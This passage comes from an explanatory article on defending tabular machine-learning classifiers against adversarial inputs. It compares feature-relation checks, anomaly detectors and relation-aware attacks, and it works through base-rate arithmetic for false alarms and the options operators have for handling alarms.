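| The target itself | (−0.30, 0.50) | 0.80 | Yes | Negative |
| Copy that reads x₂ | (0.50, −0.30) | 0.80 | Yes | Positive |
| Copy that averages both | (−0.07, −0.07) | 0 | No | Negative |

An attack crafted directly on the target changes only one feature, which breaks the proportional relation between the two. An attack crafted on the averaging copy, which ordinary training tends to produce, changes both features, so it fools the target and passes the check. A transferred input can therefore be harder to detect than one crafted on the target.

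Most relations in real data are looser. Suppose that a bank's customers have credit limits of about 20% of their income, with a typical deviation of $1,000. The operator can predict the limit from the income and compute

(recorded limit − predicted limit) / typical deviation.

A customer with an income of $50,000 and a limit of $10,000 scores 0. If an attacker raises only the income, to $80,000, the predicted limit becomes $16,000 and the score is −6, which is very unusual. If the attacker also raises the recorded limit to $16,000, the score returns to 0.

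This check is most useful when it links a feature the attacker can change to one they cannot. For example, a loan applicant may be able to overstate their income but not edit a credit limit that the bank gets from another lender. In the datasets used by Itzhakev and colleagues, experts judged that an attacker could change 109 of 115 features of a Twitter user, 45 of 74 features of an intensive-care patient and 9 of 23 features of a video transmission. This leaves the defender with 6, 29 and 14 fixed features, respectively, to check against.

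### Learning the relations from data

Operators rarely know every relation between features, so Itzhakev and colleagues also tested two general anomaly detectors, training a separate one for each class. An autoencoder reconstructs a row poorly when the row's features do not fit together in the usual way, so the detector flags rows whose reconstruction error is more than two standard deviations above the average for ordinary rows. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags rows that few splits separate from the rest. Both had false-alarm rates below 5%.

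These detectors were much better at catching inputs made through repeated queries than transferred inputs. The isolation forest flagged all the inputs from a boundary-following search on the Twitter data and 95% to 97% on the intensive-care data. When a transfer attack chose features by importance, neither detector flagged more than about 25% of the successful inputs on the Twitter data or 30% on the intensive-care data. On video transmissions, both detectors missed almost every transferred input.

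The likely reason is that the transfer attacks changed far fewer features, about 7 per user on the Twitter data compared with about 103 for the query attacks. Choosing the features at random made transferred inputs easier to spot on the intensive-care data, where the isolation forest flagged 50% to 65% of them.

The researchers' data preparation may also have made detection harder. They kept only one feature from each group with correlations above 90%. This is common practice, but it removes the strongest relations a check could use. An operator could leave the redundant features out of the classifier and keep them for the check.

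### Attacks that respect the relations

Attackers can build known relations between features into the attack. A patient's body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, so someone who weighs 80 kg and is 1.80 m tall has an index of 24.7. An attacker who lowers the weight to 70 kg can recalculate the index as 21.6.

When the formula is unknown, the attacker can estimate it. Itzhakev and colleagues trained regression models to predict four dependent features in the intensive-care data, such as scores that doctors derive from many measurements. Whenever the attack changed a row, these models updated the dependent features to match. A defender would use much the same calculation to detect a mismatch. The method requires knowing which features depend on others, and it doesn't handle circular dependencies.

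The attack methods FENCE and CaFA also preserve relations among features. FENCE, designed for security classifiers, adjusts groups of dependent features as it follows the gradient. CaFA automatically finds rules in a dataset, then modifies the altered row to satisfy them. A relation check therefore mainly stops attackers who do not know the relation or cannot change all the features in it. It also limits the directions in which the attacker can move, so some attacks will need a larger change or fail.

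### Limiting what one feature can do

A defender can also train the model so that no single feature has much influence. Suppose two models each compute a weighted sum of ten features. The first gives one feature a weight of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each, and the second gives every feature 0.10. The attacker needs to lower the score by 0.50.

| Limit on the attacker | Uneven weights | Even weights |
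|---|---|---|
| Each feature can move by at most 1 | Must change 1 feature | Must change 5 features |
| Total length of the change | Needs 0.55 | Needs 1.58 |
| Largest change to any feature, if all can move | Needs 0.50 | Needs 0.50 |

Spreading the weights evenly across features helps when each feature is hard to change, because the attacker must change more of them. The extra changes also give a relation check more chances to detect the attack. Under the limit in the last row, which is the usual one for images, the spread of the weights makes no difference, because the attacker can change every feature by the same amount and both sets of weights add up to 1.

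Itzhakev and colleagues tuned their target models partly to make them rely on a varied set of features. Other defences may have the opposite effect. Jha and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial training concentrates a model's attributions on fewer features, so a model that resists small changes to every feature may be more exposed to large changes in a few.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

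Most published tests use about as many adversarial inputs as ordinary ones, while a real service may receive very few attacks. If a share p of inputs are attacks, and a check has detection rate d and false-alarm rate a, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)a].

Suppose that a service receives a million inputs, of which 10 are attacks. Its check detects 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate inputs. On average, it detects 9.5 attacks and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. The next table keeps the detection rate at 95% and varies the false-alarm rate.

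| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 1 in 5,300 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,050 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About half |

Detection falls as the threshold becomes stricter. On its worst network in the table above, ML-LOO detected 66% of Carlini–Wagner attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate and 7% at a 1% rate. With 10 attacks in a million inputs, tightening the threshold would cut false alarms from 50,000 to 10,000, but it would also cut the average number of attacks detected from six or seven to fewer than one.

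Security products can require much lower false-alarm rates than these studies measure. Kaspersky's exercise allowed one false alarm per 100,000 clean files (0.001%), the rate in the last row of the table. A test on a thousand ordinary inputs cannot confirm such a rate, because even if it produced no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%. Confirming a rate below 0.001% would take about 300,000 ordinary inputs without a false alarm.

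Requiring two checks to agree can reduce false alarms. If two checks each have 95% detection and 1% false alarms, and their errors are independent, together they would detect 90% of attacks with 0.01% false alarms. The million inputs would then produce about 100 false alarms and 9 correct ones. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because an honest but unusual customer may set off both checks. The checks may also detect different attacks. On video transmissions, the SHAP check flagged 90% of transferred inputs in one test while the anomaly detectors flagged almost none, so requiring agreement would have lost nearly all of those detections. Accepting an alarm from either check would keep them but add false alarms.

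### What operators can do with an alarm

Gupta and colleagues suggest sending alarms to human experts, along with the earlier inputs that the new input contradicts, so the experts have something concrete to compare. But reviewing 10,000 alarms at two minutes each would take about 330 hours, a heavy burden for a service that receives a million inputs a day. Experts at the phishing-detection company studied by Apruzzese and colleagues checked some 9,000 uncertain pages in one month, so reviewing about that many alarms is possible if the traffic is slower.

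Yun and colleagues describe detection as a way to reject suspicious inputs automatically. At a 1% false-alarm rate, this would reject one in every hundred legitimate inputs, which may be acceptable for a photo upload but not for a payment or a medical test.

A less disruptive response is to give the input a second automatic check. Gmail's router, Magika, could send a suspicious file to several specialised scanners instead of one. A false alarm would then use some extra computing time, but the recipient would still get the file. At Gmail's scale, though, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean billions of extra scans a week.

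The operator can reduce the load by checking only the outputs that an attacker would want. A malware author wants the classifier to label a file harmless, so files the classifier blocks need no check. The operator can also run a new check on ordinary traffic before acting on its alarms, to see how many to expect. To measure how many transferred inputs the check would catch, the operator would have to craft inputs on separately trained shadow models, as Itzhakev and colleagues did.
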